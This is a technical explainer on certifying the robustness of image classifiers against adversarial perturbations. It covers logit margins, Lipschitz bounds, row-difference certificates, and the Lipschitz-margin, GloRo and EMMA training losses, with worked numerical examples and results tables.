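# Tightening Lipschitz margin certificates with class-pair and local Lipschitz bounds

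## How a logit margin and a Lipschitz bound give a certified radius

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, as a list of pixel values, and produces a score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Many classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which keeps their order and so does not change the prediction. In the early 2010s, researchers found that a change to the image too small to see can often flip the prediction of a trained neural network. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Many defences followed, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they typically held against the known attacks and then weakened under stronger or better-tuned ones.

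A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given distance of the input, called the certified radius, can change the prediction. Distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The certificate proves only that the prediction is stable, so an incorrect prediction can also have a valid certificate.

The certificates that take the least computation use two numbers: the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the logits can change as the input moves. A walker 100 metres above the sea, where no slope is steeper than one in two, must be at least 200 metres from the shore. The margin corresponds to the walker's height, and the Lipschitz constant to the steepest slope.

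### Lipschitz constants and the layer-product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest ratio ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ over pairs of different inputs, where ‖·‖ denotes Euclidean length. If the constant is L, an input change of length r changes the output by at most L·r. The global constant covers all pairs of inputs, while a local constant covers only pairs inside a stated neighbourhood, usually a ball of radius ε around one input, and so is never larger than the global one.

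Computing the constant of a neural network exactly is NP-hard, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, and in practice people work with upper bounds. The standard bound follows from the way a network chains its layers. If the first layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the second by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector. The fixed vector cancels when one output is subtracted from another, which leaves the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. For a network with K linear layers this gives the layer-product bound:

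L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖

Power iteration estimates each spectral norm ‖W‖. It starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by W, then by the transpose of W, and rescales the result to length one. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the factor by which W stretches it approaches ‖W‖. After T rounds the error is of order (σ₂/σ₁)^T, where σ₁ = ‖W‖ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values of W, so convergence is slow when they are close.

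Power iteration approaches the norm ‖W‖ from below, because W stretches no vector by more than a factor of ‖W‖. Stopping early therefore underestimates the norm and makes the certified radius too large. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives a correction term that turns the estimate into an upper bound with a stated probability. Running power iteration from 128 random starting vectors and keeping the largest bound brings the chance of failure below one in a trillion. A full singular value decomposition is the slower alternative.

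### From the margin to a radius

Let z be the vector of logits at an input x, y the true class (which the classifier predicts correctly), i a rival class and m the margin. If L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector, a perturbation δ changes that vector by Δz, with ‖Δz‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

The prediction depends only on gaps between logits. The gap z_y − z_i is the dot product of z with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. That vector has length √(1² + (−1)²) = √2. A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the gap changes by at most √2·‖Δz‖, which is at most √2·L‖δ‖. Every gap starts at m or more. No rival can therefore catch up while

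‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L)

This is the whole-network certificate. The √2 is the length of the vector that subtracts one logit from another. Tsuzuku and colleagues derive the same factor slightly differently. A perturbation δ can move the logit vector by at most L‖δ‖, and the gap closes fastest when that movement is split equally between lowering the true class's logit and raising the rival's. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and a bound of L = 4, the margin is 2 and the certified radius is 2/(1.414 × 4), or about 0.35.

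Doubling every logit doubles both the margin and the Lipschitz constant, which leaves the certified radius unchanged because it depends on their ratio. A small Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't guarantee a large radius by itself.

The derivation is wasteful in one respect: it bounds the movement of the entire logit vector, although only differences matter. Let L_yi instead be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the single function z_y − z_i. Rival i cannot overtake within a distance of (z_y − z_i)/L_yi, and so no rival at all can overtake within

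r = min over i ≠ y of (z_y − z_i) / L_yi

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved a certificate of this form with local constants in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives the same minimum over the other classes. Setting every L_yi to √2·L gives the whole-network certificate. When the true label is unknown, the predicted class replaces y.

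The class that sets the minimum is the binding class, and it need not be the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up's logit is 2 below the top logit, with a pair bound of 4, and the third-place class's logit is 3 below, with a pair bound of 10. The runner-up cannot overtake the top class within a radius of 2/4 = 0.5, but the same guarantee holds for the third-place class only within 3/10 = 0.3, which is therefore the certified radius.

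Pair bounds can be much smaller than the whole-network bound because changes common to both logits cancel in their difference. For example, adding the same steep function to every logit raises each logit's Lipschitz constant but leaves the differences between logits, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. For a linear classifier, whose logits are dot products of the input with one weight vector per class, Hein and Andriushchenko show that the pair certificate is exact, meaning the radius equals the distance to the nearest decision boundary.

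### Three places where radius is lost

For a deep network the certificate normally falls short of that distance. Tsuzuku and colleagues set out the shortfall as a chain of inequalities:

margin/(computed bound) ≤ margin/(true global constant) ≤ margin/(local constant) ≤ distance to the nearest adversarial example

(with the constants all taken for logit differences, so that the √2 drops out). Each inequality sign is a place where radius can disappear.

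The computed bound exceeds the true global constant because multiplying the layers' norms treats the direction one layer stretches most as the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer triples the second and leaves the first unchanged. Each has spectral norm 3, so the product is 9, but together they stretch every vector by exactly 3. In the ordinarily trained network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, this loss was much larger than the other two. Row-difference certificates, which use the distance between two rows of the last weight matrix, and pair bounds traced through more of the network can both reduce this loss, since √2 times the layer product is just one loose upper bound on a pair's true constant.

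The global Lipschitz constant exceeds the local one. Hein and Andriushchenko describe an ideal robust classifier as nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. These transitions alone set the global constant, so an image far from all of them gets a smaller certified radius than its local constant would give. Local bounds address this by restricting each neuron to the interval of values it can take near the input, or by dropping neurons whose output cannot change there.

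Researchers disagree about how much using a global Lipschitz constant must weaken certificates. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if a classifier's local constants certify a finite set of points, then another classifier exists that gives those points the same labels and certifies all of them with its global constant. Points with different labels and certificates at ε must lie more than 2ε apart, so one can build a function that rises at the same steady slope away from the midlines between them. The loss from using a global constant instead of local ones is therefore a property of particular networks, not of classification in general. As the paper acknowledges, the theorem doesn't establish that training will find such a function, or that anyone can compute a tight enough bound on its constant.

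Even with an exact local Lipschitz constant, the certified radius can be smaller than the distance to the nearest decision boundary. How quickly the logit gap closes depends on the slope of the logit difference along the path to the perturbed image. The local constant instead uses the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, which may occur in another direction or only over a short stretch. This underestimate disappears when the slope is uniform. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks whose score has a gradient of length one around the boundary, and for these networks the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary.

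### Bounds that hold only near one input

A local Lipschitz bound, unlike a global one, cannot certify a radius larger than that of the ball where it holds. Suppose the gap between two logits is 2 at an image, and the Lipschitz constant of their difference is at most 4 within a ball of radius 0.1 around it. Dividing 2 by 4 gives 0.5, but the certified radius is only 0.1 because the function may be much steeper outside the ball. In general, if a local pair bound L_yi(R) holds inside a ball of radius R, the certified radius is the smaller of R and the minimum of (z_y − z_i)/L_yi(R) over rival classes i.

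A single local computation therefore determines whether a prediction is safe at a given ε. Brau and colleagues call this task verification, as opposed to certification, which returns a radius. Getting a radius from local bounds requires a search over ball sizes. Enlarging the ball raises the ceiling R on the certified radius, but the true Lipschitz constant over a larger ball is at least as large, so the quotient of the margin and the Lipschitz bound tends to fall. The best certificate is where R equals this quotient. Hein and Andriushchenko found it by binary search over R, computing a new bound at each step. A global constant needs no search because it holds over the whole space.

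Global bounds also need less computation per image, because one can compute the bound once, store it, and certify each new image with little more than a subtraction and a division. Local bounds have to be recomputed for every image, and Leino and colleagues point out that their memory use grows with the number of images processed together.

One can estimate the local Lipschitz constant by measuring gradients at many random points in the ball and keeping the largest, but the estimate will be at or below the true constant because the sample may miss the steepest point. Luo and colleagues stress that such estimates yield no formal certificate, even when extrapolated statistically.

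### Training on worst-case logits

An ordinarily trained network has such a large Lipschitz bound that its certificates are close to worthless, so the certificate has to enter training. The usual device is to train on pessimistic logits. For a target radius ε, add √2·ε·L to every logit except the true class's, and compute the loss on the result:

z*_y = z_y, and z*_i = z_i + √2·ε·L for every rival i

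The whole-network certificate covers radius ε if the true class still has the highest score after √2·ε·L is added to every other logit. In the earlier example, with logits of 5, 3 and 1 and L = 4, a target of ε = 0.25 adds 1.41. This raises the runner-up to 4.41, which is below 5, so the certificate covers that radius. A target of 0.5 adds 2.83 and raises the runner-up to 5.83, so the certificate does not cover it. With pair bounds, the amount added to each other logit i is ε·L_yi.

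Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, depends only on the gaps between the true logit and its rivals. Lee, Lee and Park, in *Supplementary Material for Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, prove that the cross-entropy on worst-case logits is at least as large as the cross-entropy at any perturbed input in the ball. The worst-case logits combine the greatest gain of every rival, which a single perturbation may not be able to produce. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss an attacker could cause.

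In the formula, a Lipschitz bound that is twice too large has the same effect as a target radius that is twice too large, so training flattens the function more than the real ε requires. Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that, at the extreme, the best solution becomes a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, blame this over-regularization for the low accuracy of certified networks on unaltered images. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) had reported a matching symptom, underfitting, in which certificates were about as poor on the training images as on new ones and extra capacity hardly helped.

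Because the loss includes the Lipschitz bound, training also adjusts the network's weights in ways that make the bound tighter. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) treats this as the key to the whole approach. A bound that seems too loose to be useful on an ordinary network can be adequate on one trained with it.

### Accuracy measures and test radii

Papers usually report three percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. PGD accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the ball of radius ε. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with a certificate that holds at radius ε. The true robust accuracy lies between certified and PGD accuracy,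 since an attack can miss adversarial examples and a certificate can fail to cover images that are in fact robust.

The usual radius on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, is ε = 1.58 with pixel values between 0 and 1, which is large enough to turn two pixels from black to white. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), it is 36/255, or about 0.14. An attacker could then change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about two-thirds of a step.

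Three CIFAR-10 networks from Huang and colleagues, all with the same architecture, show why all three figures are necessary. The second and third networks differ only in how many rounds of power iteration each training step ran from a random start.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| Certified, 2 rounds | 76.7 | 69.0 | 0.5 |
| Certified, 10 rounds | 72.0 | 65.8 | 51.6 |

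With two rounds, the spectral norms were inaccurate, and training fitted the network to the errors. This network resisted the attack better than the ten-round network but received almost no certificates. For the ten-round network, 14.2% of the test images withstood the attack without receiving a certificate, and a tighter bound could add certificates only among these images.

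## Lipschitz-margin training: using differences between last-layer rows

In most classifiers the last layer is linear. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix W, with one row per class, to produce the logits. The whole-network certificate depends on W only through its spectral norm. Using the rows themselves gives a radius at least as large, with almost no extra computation.

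Tsuzuku and colleagues proved both certificates in 2018. Proposition 1 gives the whole-network certificate, margin/(√2·L), and Proposition 2 gives the row-difference certificate, which replaces √2·‖W‖ with the distance between two rows of W. They also introduced Lipschitz-margin training, which trains a network on worst-case logits so that its certificates reach a chosen radius.

### Deriving the row-difference certificate

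Let h(x) be the features, w_i the row of W for class i, b_i the fixed number (the bias) that the last layer adds to logit i, and L_sub an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last. The gap between the true class y and a rival i is

z_y − z_i = (w_y − w_i) · h(x) + (b_y − b_i)

A perturbation δ moves the features by some Δh and leaves the biases alone, so the gap changes by (w_y − w_i)·Δh. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖w_y − w_i‖·‖Δh‖, and ‖Δh‖ is at most L_sub·‖δ‖. The product L_sub·‖w_y − w_i‖ is therefore a pair bound, and the certified radius is

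r = min over i ≠ y of (z_y − z_i) / (L_sub · ‖w_y − w_i‖)

This radius is never smaller than the whole-network radius, provided that both certificates use the same L_sub and the whole-network one takes L = ‖W‖·L_sub. To see why, let e_y be the vector with 1 in position y and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the transpose of W by e_y picks out the row w_y, so w_y − w_i = Wᵀ(e_y − e_i). The vector e_y − e_i has length √2, and Wᵀ has the same spectral norm as W. Hence

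‖w_y − w_i‖ ≤ √2 · ‖W‖

Each gap is at least the margin, and each pair bound is at most √2·L, so no quotient can fall below margin/(√2·L).

Equality holds for a pair when Wᵀ stretches e_y − e_i by the full factor ‖W‖. It holds for all pairs exactly when the rows have equal lengths and every two rows have the same inner product, which must be zero or negative. The two certificates then give the same radius. Orthonormal rows meet this condition, with ‖W‖ = 1 and every two rows √2 apart. So do three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with ‖W‖ ≈ 1.22 and distances of about 1.73. Rows of unit length don't always meet it, so the row distances can still help in networks like those of *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021), which scale each last-layer row to length one without making the rows orthogonal.

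The certificates differ most when the rows have a large component in common. Each row can be written as w_i = c + v_i, where c is the same for all classes. The shared part adds c·h(x) to every logit, which cannot change the prediction, and c cancels in w_y − w_i, but the spectral norm ‖W‖ still includes it. If c is the average of the K rows and has length s, then ‖W‖ is at least s·√K, because Wᵀ maps the unit vector whose entries all equal 1/√K to √K·c. A shared component of a given length therefore reduces the radius of the whole-network certificate more as the number of classes grows, and at 1,000 classes √K is about 32.

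*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the whole-network certificate, with its factor of √2, is the best possible when only the Lipschitz constant is known, because some function with that constant has its top two logits meet at exactly the certified distance. The row-difference certificate gets a larger radius by also using the last layer's weights.

### A three-class example

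Suppose the last layer has rows (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0) for classes 1, 2 and 3, with biases 0, 0.9 and 0, and the earlier layers have Lipschitz constant 1. If an image has features (t, 1.2), its logits are 2t + 1.2, 2t − 0.3 and 2t, so the network predicts class 1, with class 3 as the runner-up.

The spectral norm of W is √12, or about 3.46, and multiplying it by √2 gives 4.90. The margin is 1.2, so the whole-network radius is 1.2/4.90 = 0.245. The row distances give much more:

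| Rival | Logit gap | Distance between rows | Radius against this rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Class 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The certified radius is 0.75, about three times the whole-network figure. Class 2 determines this radius even though class 3 has the higher logit, because the gap to class 2 can close twice as fast.

In feature space, 0.75 is the exact distance to the decision boundary. Lowering the second feature by 0.75, to 0.45, makes the logits of classes 1 and 2 equal at 2t + 0.45. An attacker, however, changes pixels, and whether a pixel change of length 0.75 can produce this feature change depends on the earlier layers. The image's true distance to the boundary may therefore be larger.

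One can also bound each logit separately and add the two bounds. For a linear layer, the bound on a single logit is the length of its row, which is √5 ≈ 2.24 for classes 1 and 2, and 2 for class 3. This gives 1.2/4.24 = 0.283 against class 3 and 1.5/4.47 = 0.335 against class 2, so the certified radius is 0.283. This is only slightly larger than the whole-network radius, because the shared entry of 2 counts once in each logit's bound instead of cancelling. Leino and colleagues state their theory with separate bounds and note that in practice one can bound the difference directly.

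Subtracting the shared component before computing the spectral norm recovers much of the difference. Subtracting (2, 0) from every row leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), which give the same predictions as the original rows on every input. The spectral norm drops to √2, and the whole-network radius rises to 1.2/2 = 0.6. Dividing each gap by its own row distance raises the radius from 0.6 to 0.75. The centred whole-network certificate still divides the runner-up's gap of 1.2 by 2, although the runner-up's row is only 1 away from class 1's row.

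### What the row distances cost

All the distances follow from the K-by-K matrix WWᵀ, which holds the inner product of every two rows:

‖w_y − w_i‖² = w_y·w_y + w_i·w_i − 2·w_y·w_i

This matrix needs to be computed only once per model, after training. Ten classes have 45 distinct distances, and 1,000 classes have 499,500, which take up about two megabytes at four bytes each. Certifying an image then requires one subtraction and one division per rival class, and a minimum over the results. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that the distances can also be computed for each input instead of stored, and that the whole-network certificate may be better for small embedded devices.

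Storing one bound per pair suits software whose answers must be correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program written in Dafny, a language whose tools check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. After training, the program computes and stores a bound for each pair of logits, then uses these bounds to certify any output at any radius.

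Bounding L_sub is the larger task because the earlier layers do most of the computation in a modern network. Many of them are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights over the image. A convolution is linear, but its full matrix would be enormous. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid writing it out by using automatic differentiation, the routine that computes gradients in training. If M is the layer's matrix, the gradient of ½‖Mu‖² with respect to u is MᵀMu, which is one round of power iteration. They run one round per training step, starting from the previous step's vector, because the weights change little between steps.

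The same approach covers the other common parts of an image classifier. A residual block adds its input to the output of a small subnetwork. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the Lipschitz constants, so if the subnetwork has bound B, the block has bound 1 + B. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel of the features, is a fixed linear map after training. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound it together with the preceding convolution, which avoids multiplying two worst cases that may not occur in the same direction.

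### Where an ordinary network loses its radius

Tsuzuku and colleagues then measured the gap between the certified radius and the distance to an adversarial example, and identified which step of the certificate caused it. They used a small MNIST network with two convolutions of 16 and 32 channels, a layer of 100 neurons and a last layer of 10. They computed the certified radius with the row-difference certificate, so the figures already included the tighter bound on the last layer. They found adversarial examples with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear function and steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

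Each number in the table is the factor by which one step shrinks the radius, and 1 would mean no loss.

| Training | Computed bound against global constant | Global constant against local constant | Local constant against the attack's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.9 | 1.13 | 1.82 |
| Lipschitz-margin | 1.42 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

For a network trained on images altered by an attack (adversarial training), the paper gives only the factor in the last column, which was above 2.4.

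In the ordinary network the three factors multiply to about 82, which agrees with the ratio of the median distance to an adversarial example (0.97) to the median certified radius (0.012). Nearly all of the shortfall came from the computed bound. Since the certificate already used row differences, most of the bound's factor of 39.9 must come from multiplying the norms of the earlier layers. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found a similar gap, with a layer-product bound of 727 for a classifier whose largest measured constant was 19.3.

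The layer product is loose partly because it holds for any activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. As *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out, it therefore ignores that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. The same paper says the layer product is arguably still the most popular bound for large networks because it is easy to compute. Replacing only the last layer's norm does not tighten the bounds on the other layers, which is why later methods, such as that of *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), bound each logit difference through the whole network.

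### How much to read into the factor of 1.13

The factor of 1.13 means that the estimated global constant was typically only 13% larger than the estimated local constant around an image. If the estimates were right, computing the exact global constant would have multiplied the certified radius by about 40, and computing exact local constants would have increased it by only another 13%, a small gain for a large computation. Integer programming can find exact local constants for ReLU networks, but only for small ones (Luo, 2025, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*).

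The estimates are uncertain, though. For each image, Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the length of the gradient at 100 copies with random noise added, and took the largest as the local constant. They took the largest of these local estimates as the global constant. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) also uses maxima over data, but only as lower bounds on the true constant. If the true global constant was higher than the estimate, the computed bound was less loose than 39.9 suggests, and the loss from using a global constant was correspondingly larger than 1.13.

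The noise was also large compared with the certified radii. Its variance in each pixel was one divided by the number of pixels, so almost every noisy copy was at a distance of about 1 from the original image. That is roughly the distance of a typical adversarial example for the ordinary network, and about 80 times the median certified radius. The local Lipschitz constant could be far lower in a much smaller ball around the image, and these samples would not show it.

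The ratio also compares two true constants, while a certificate uses computed bounds. Restricting the computation to a small ball can rule out combinations of neuron behaviour that the layer product includes, so a local bound can also reduce the factor of 39.9. Huang and colleagues later trained networks with local bounds and reported better clean and certified accuracy than the best earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The 1.13 came from one network with about 166,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence about larger networks or harder images.

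DeepFool adds a smaller uncertainty to the factor of 1.82, because the attack finds a nearby adversarial example but not necessarily the nearest one. The true distance may therefore be shorter and the loss smaller.

### What the training certified in 2018

Basic Lipschitz-margin training uses the whole-network certificate to set the amount it adds to each rival class's logit. A variant that Tsuzuku and colleagues call LMT++ uses the distances between last-layer rows instead, adding ε·L_sub·‖w_y − w_i‖ to the logit of rival class i. A component shared by all the rows therefore no longer increases the penalty.

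Applying the full addition from the start made training unstable, so they raised ε gradually over the first five passes through the training data. They also added nothing for misclassified images and, for correctly classified images, capped the addition at the current margin. With this cap, the runner-up's score in the loss could equal the true class's score but not exceed it.

On the small MNIST network, the training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. Changing one pixel from black to white is a perturbation of length 1, so the certificate ruled out every single-pixel attack for more than half of the test images. The new median slightly exceeded 0.97, the median distance at which DeepFool had fooled the ordinary network. The training made the network more robust and also tightened the certificates, reducing the median ratio of the attack's distance to the certified radius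 to 1.72.

These radii were modest by other measures. If an attacker can change every pixel, a Euclidean radius of 1.02 guarantees safety only up to a change of 0.036 per pixel. Kolter and Wong had certified more than 94% of images against changes of 0.1 per pixel with the same architecture, though their method required far more computation. Fewer than half the images had a certificate at ε = 1.58, the usual test radius for MNIST, because the median radius was 1.02.

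The larger experiment used a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their training with three ways of keeping weights small: weight decay, which penalizes large weights; Parseval networks, which push each weight matrix towards orthogonality; and a penalty on the spectral norms. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly, without an attack and under the Carlini–Wagner attack at three distances.

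| Training | No attack | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-margin | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Weight decay | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| Parseval network | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |

The three alternatives hardly differed from one another. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, whose rescaling can undo a penalty on the weight matrices. Their own bound includes this rescaling. Their method also enlarges the margin, while the alternatives rely on the ordinary loss for that.

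The median certified radius was just above 0.029, but 55% of the images withstood the attack at 0.5, about 17 times that radius. Some of this gap may be due to a weak attack, since it ran for only 100 iterations with no random restarts. Even so, the certificates for this deeper network were not nearly tight, unlike those for the small MNIST network. Raising the target radius to 0.1 and replacing some convolutions with average pooling increased the median certified radius to more than 0.08, but clean accuracy fell to 86%.

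A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which published the work, found the experiments unconvincing because they included too few comparisons with existing methods. Brau and colleagues still present the loss in their 2026 tutorial as one of the main ways to train Lipschitz-bounded networks, with a temperature parameter that Prach and Lampert added later. Larger temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

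## GloRo and EMMA: pair bounds in the loss, from 10 to 1,000 classes

Lipschitz-margin training raises the logits of rival classes inside the loss. GloRo ("globally robust"), which Leino and colleagues published in 2021, instead keeps the existing logits unchanged and adds one that stands for "cannot certify". If this extra logit is the highest, the network abstains. Otherwise, its prediction is certified at radius ε.

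### How the extra logit depends on the pair bound

Let j be the class the original network predicts. The extra logit is the highest score that any rival could reach, relative to class j, within distance ε:

z_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (z_i + ε·L_ji)

If z_j is larger than z_⊥, then every gap z_j − z_i is larger than ε·L_ji, so the pair certificate covers ε.

With the whole-network bound, every rival gets the same addition, so the runner-up always sets the extra logit. Pair bounds can change that. Take the three-class example from the previous section, with last-layer rows (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), and set t = 1, so that the logits are 3.2, 1.7 and 2. At ε = 0.5, three ways of bounding the gaps give these scores:

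| Bound on the gap to class 1 | Class 2, raised | Class 3, raised | Extra logit | Certified at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2 times the whole-network bound | 4.15 | 4.45 | 4.45 | No |
| Sum of two single-logit bounds | 3.94 | 4.12 | 4.12 | No |
| Row difference | 2.70 | 2.50 | 2.70 | Yes |

With row differences, class 2 sets the extra logit once ε exceeds 0.3, although class 3 is the runner-up. Class 2 starts 0.3 lower than class 3 but rises twice as fast, so class 3 sets the extra logit only at smaller ε. At ε = 0.75, the certified radius found earlier, the extra logit reaches the predicted class's score of 3.2.

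Training needs no special procedure. The extra class is never the correct answer, so ordinary cross-entropy penalizes the network whenever z_⊥ is high:

loss = −log( e^{z_y} / (e^{z_⊥} + Σ e^{z_i}) ), with the sum over all the original classes

Leino and colleagues got higher certified accuracy from a two-part loss modelled on TRADES, an earlier method of adversarial training. The first part is the cross-entropy on the original logits. The second is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the outputs with and without the extra class. Raising λ puts more weight on certificates relative to correct predictions.

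### Which pair bound GloRo uses

Later papers disagree about how GloRo defines L_ji. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* describes it as the sum of two single-logit constants, while Huang and colleagues describe a form equivalent to last-layer row differences. The original paper supports both descriptions. Its main text defines the extra logit with K_i + K_j, where K_i bounds the Lipschitz constant of logit i alone, but calls this conservative and says that "in practice" one can use the constant of the difference z_j − z_i instead. An appendix defines that version and proves that its certificates are valid.

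The software documentation suggests that the released library uses the second version, which bounds row differences, though GloRo's theory supports either. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's *gloro* describes a function that returns a table of Lipschitz constants, one for each pair of classes, with −1 on the diagonal. PyPI's *gloro*, the page for an earlier release, describes one constant per rival class for each input. Neither page explains how the library computes these constants. A sum K_i + K_j would also give one value per pair, but a program that used only sums could store one number per class, so a table of pairs makes more sense if the library bounds differences.

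With last-layer bounds, K_i = L_sub·‖w_i‖, so the sum K_j + K_i is L_sub·(‖w_j‖ + ‖w_i‖), while the row difference gives L_sub·‖w_j − w_i‖. By the triangle inequality, the sum is never smaller. For two rows of equal length at an angle θ, the row-difference bound is sin(θ/2) times the sum. The two bounds are equal when the rows point in opposite directions, but the sum is 41% larger at a right angle and twice as large at 60 degrees.

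Ten rows cannot all point in opposite directions, so the distance between two rows is on average less than the sum of their lengths. For K rows of equal length s, the root-mean-square distance is at most s·√(2K/(K−1)), which is 1.49s for ten classes. The sum is always 2s, at least 34% larger. If the loss used the sum, a network meant to be safe at 36/255 would train as if the target were about 48/255.

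This affects any paper that uses GloRo as a baseline. If the researchers reimplemented GloRo with summed constants, part of their improvement may come from bounding differences, which GloRo's appendix already allowed. If they copied the published accuracy, the result reflects whichever bound Leino and colleagues used, however the later paper describes it. The published accuracy has also changed. The 2021 paper gives 58.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, while the library's documentation lists 60.0% for the same radius and architecture (six convolutional and two fully connected layers). A new method that certifies 60% therefore improves on the 2021 result by 1.6 percentage points but only matches the documented one.

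### Why penalizing one rival is unstable with many classes

GloRo's loss penalizes the raised score of only one rival, the one that sets z_⊥. The other rivals enter the loss with their ordinary logits. Leino and colleagues presented this as an advantage over Lipschitz-margin training, because the loss does not penalize classes whose decision boundaries are far from the image.

With many classes, though, several rivals can be almost equally close. Suppose every rival has a logit of 0 and an ε·L_yi of 4. The extra logit is then 4, but only one rival is selected to set it. The gradient that lowers a rival's logit is proportional to the sum of the exponentials that contain that logit. This sum is e⁰ + e⁴ ≈ 56 for the selected rival and e⁰ = 1 for each of the others. The update therefore lowers the selected rival's logit far more than the others, and a different rival is selected at the next update.

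Each rival is selected in about one of every nine updates for the image when there are nine rivals, but only one in 999 when there are 999. Training normally uses each image once per pass through the data, and GloRo's longest runs took 800 passes, so some rivals would never be selected for that image. Updates for other images of the same class help, since they lower many of the same rivals. Even so, the penalty keeps switching between classes, and lowering one raised score has little effect on the others.

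### The EMMA loss

Kai Hu and colleagues, among them Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, addressed this with a loss called Efficient Margin Maximization, or EMMA. They introduced it in 2023 together with a new network design, and their code is on GitHub. EMMA penalizes the worst case for every rival at once. In its basic form, with each rival raised by the full amount for radius ε, the loss is:

EMMA = −log( e^{z_y} / (e^{z_y} + Σ over i ≠ y of e^{z_i + ε·L_yi}) )

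Dividing through by e^{z_y} gives an equivalent form in terms of the gaps:

EMMA = log( 1 + Σ over i ≠ y of e^{−(z_y − z_i − ε·L_yi)} )

Each exponent contains the amount by which the gap to rival i exceeds what the certificate requires. A rival with a large surplus adds almost nothing to the sum, so classes with distant boundaries still have little influence. Rivals that are almost equally close get almost equal gradients, and a small change in the logits cannot suddenly shift the penalty from one class to another. If the loss on an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the sum is below 1, so every gap is larger than ε·L_yi and the image is certified at ε. A certified image can still have a loss above log 2, because many small terms can add up to more than 1 even when every gap is large enough.

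The number of classes therefore affects EMMA more than GloRo's loss. In the example above, let the true class's logit be 10, so that every gap is well over the required 4:

| Classes | GloRo's cross-entropy | EMMA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 1.25 |

With 1,000 classes, EMMA keeps widening the gaps even after an image is certified. If all the rivals are tied, the loss falls below log 2 only when each gap exceeds ε·L_yi by more than log(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. The network can widen the gaps this much by scaling up all its logits, which does not make it more robust.

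In 2018, LMT++ raised the logit of every rival class by that class's own row distance. GloRo later narrowed the penalty to one rival, and EMMA went back to raising every rival.

### The cost at 10, 200 and 1,000 classes

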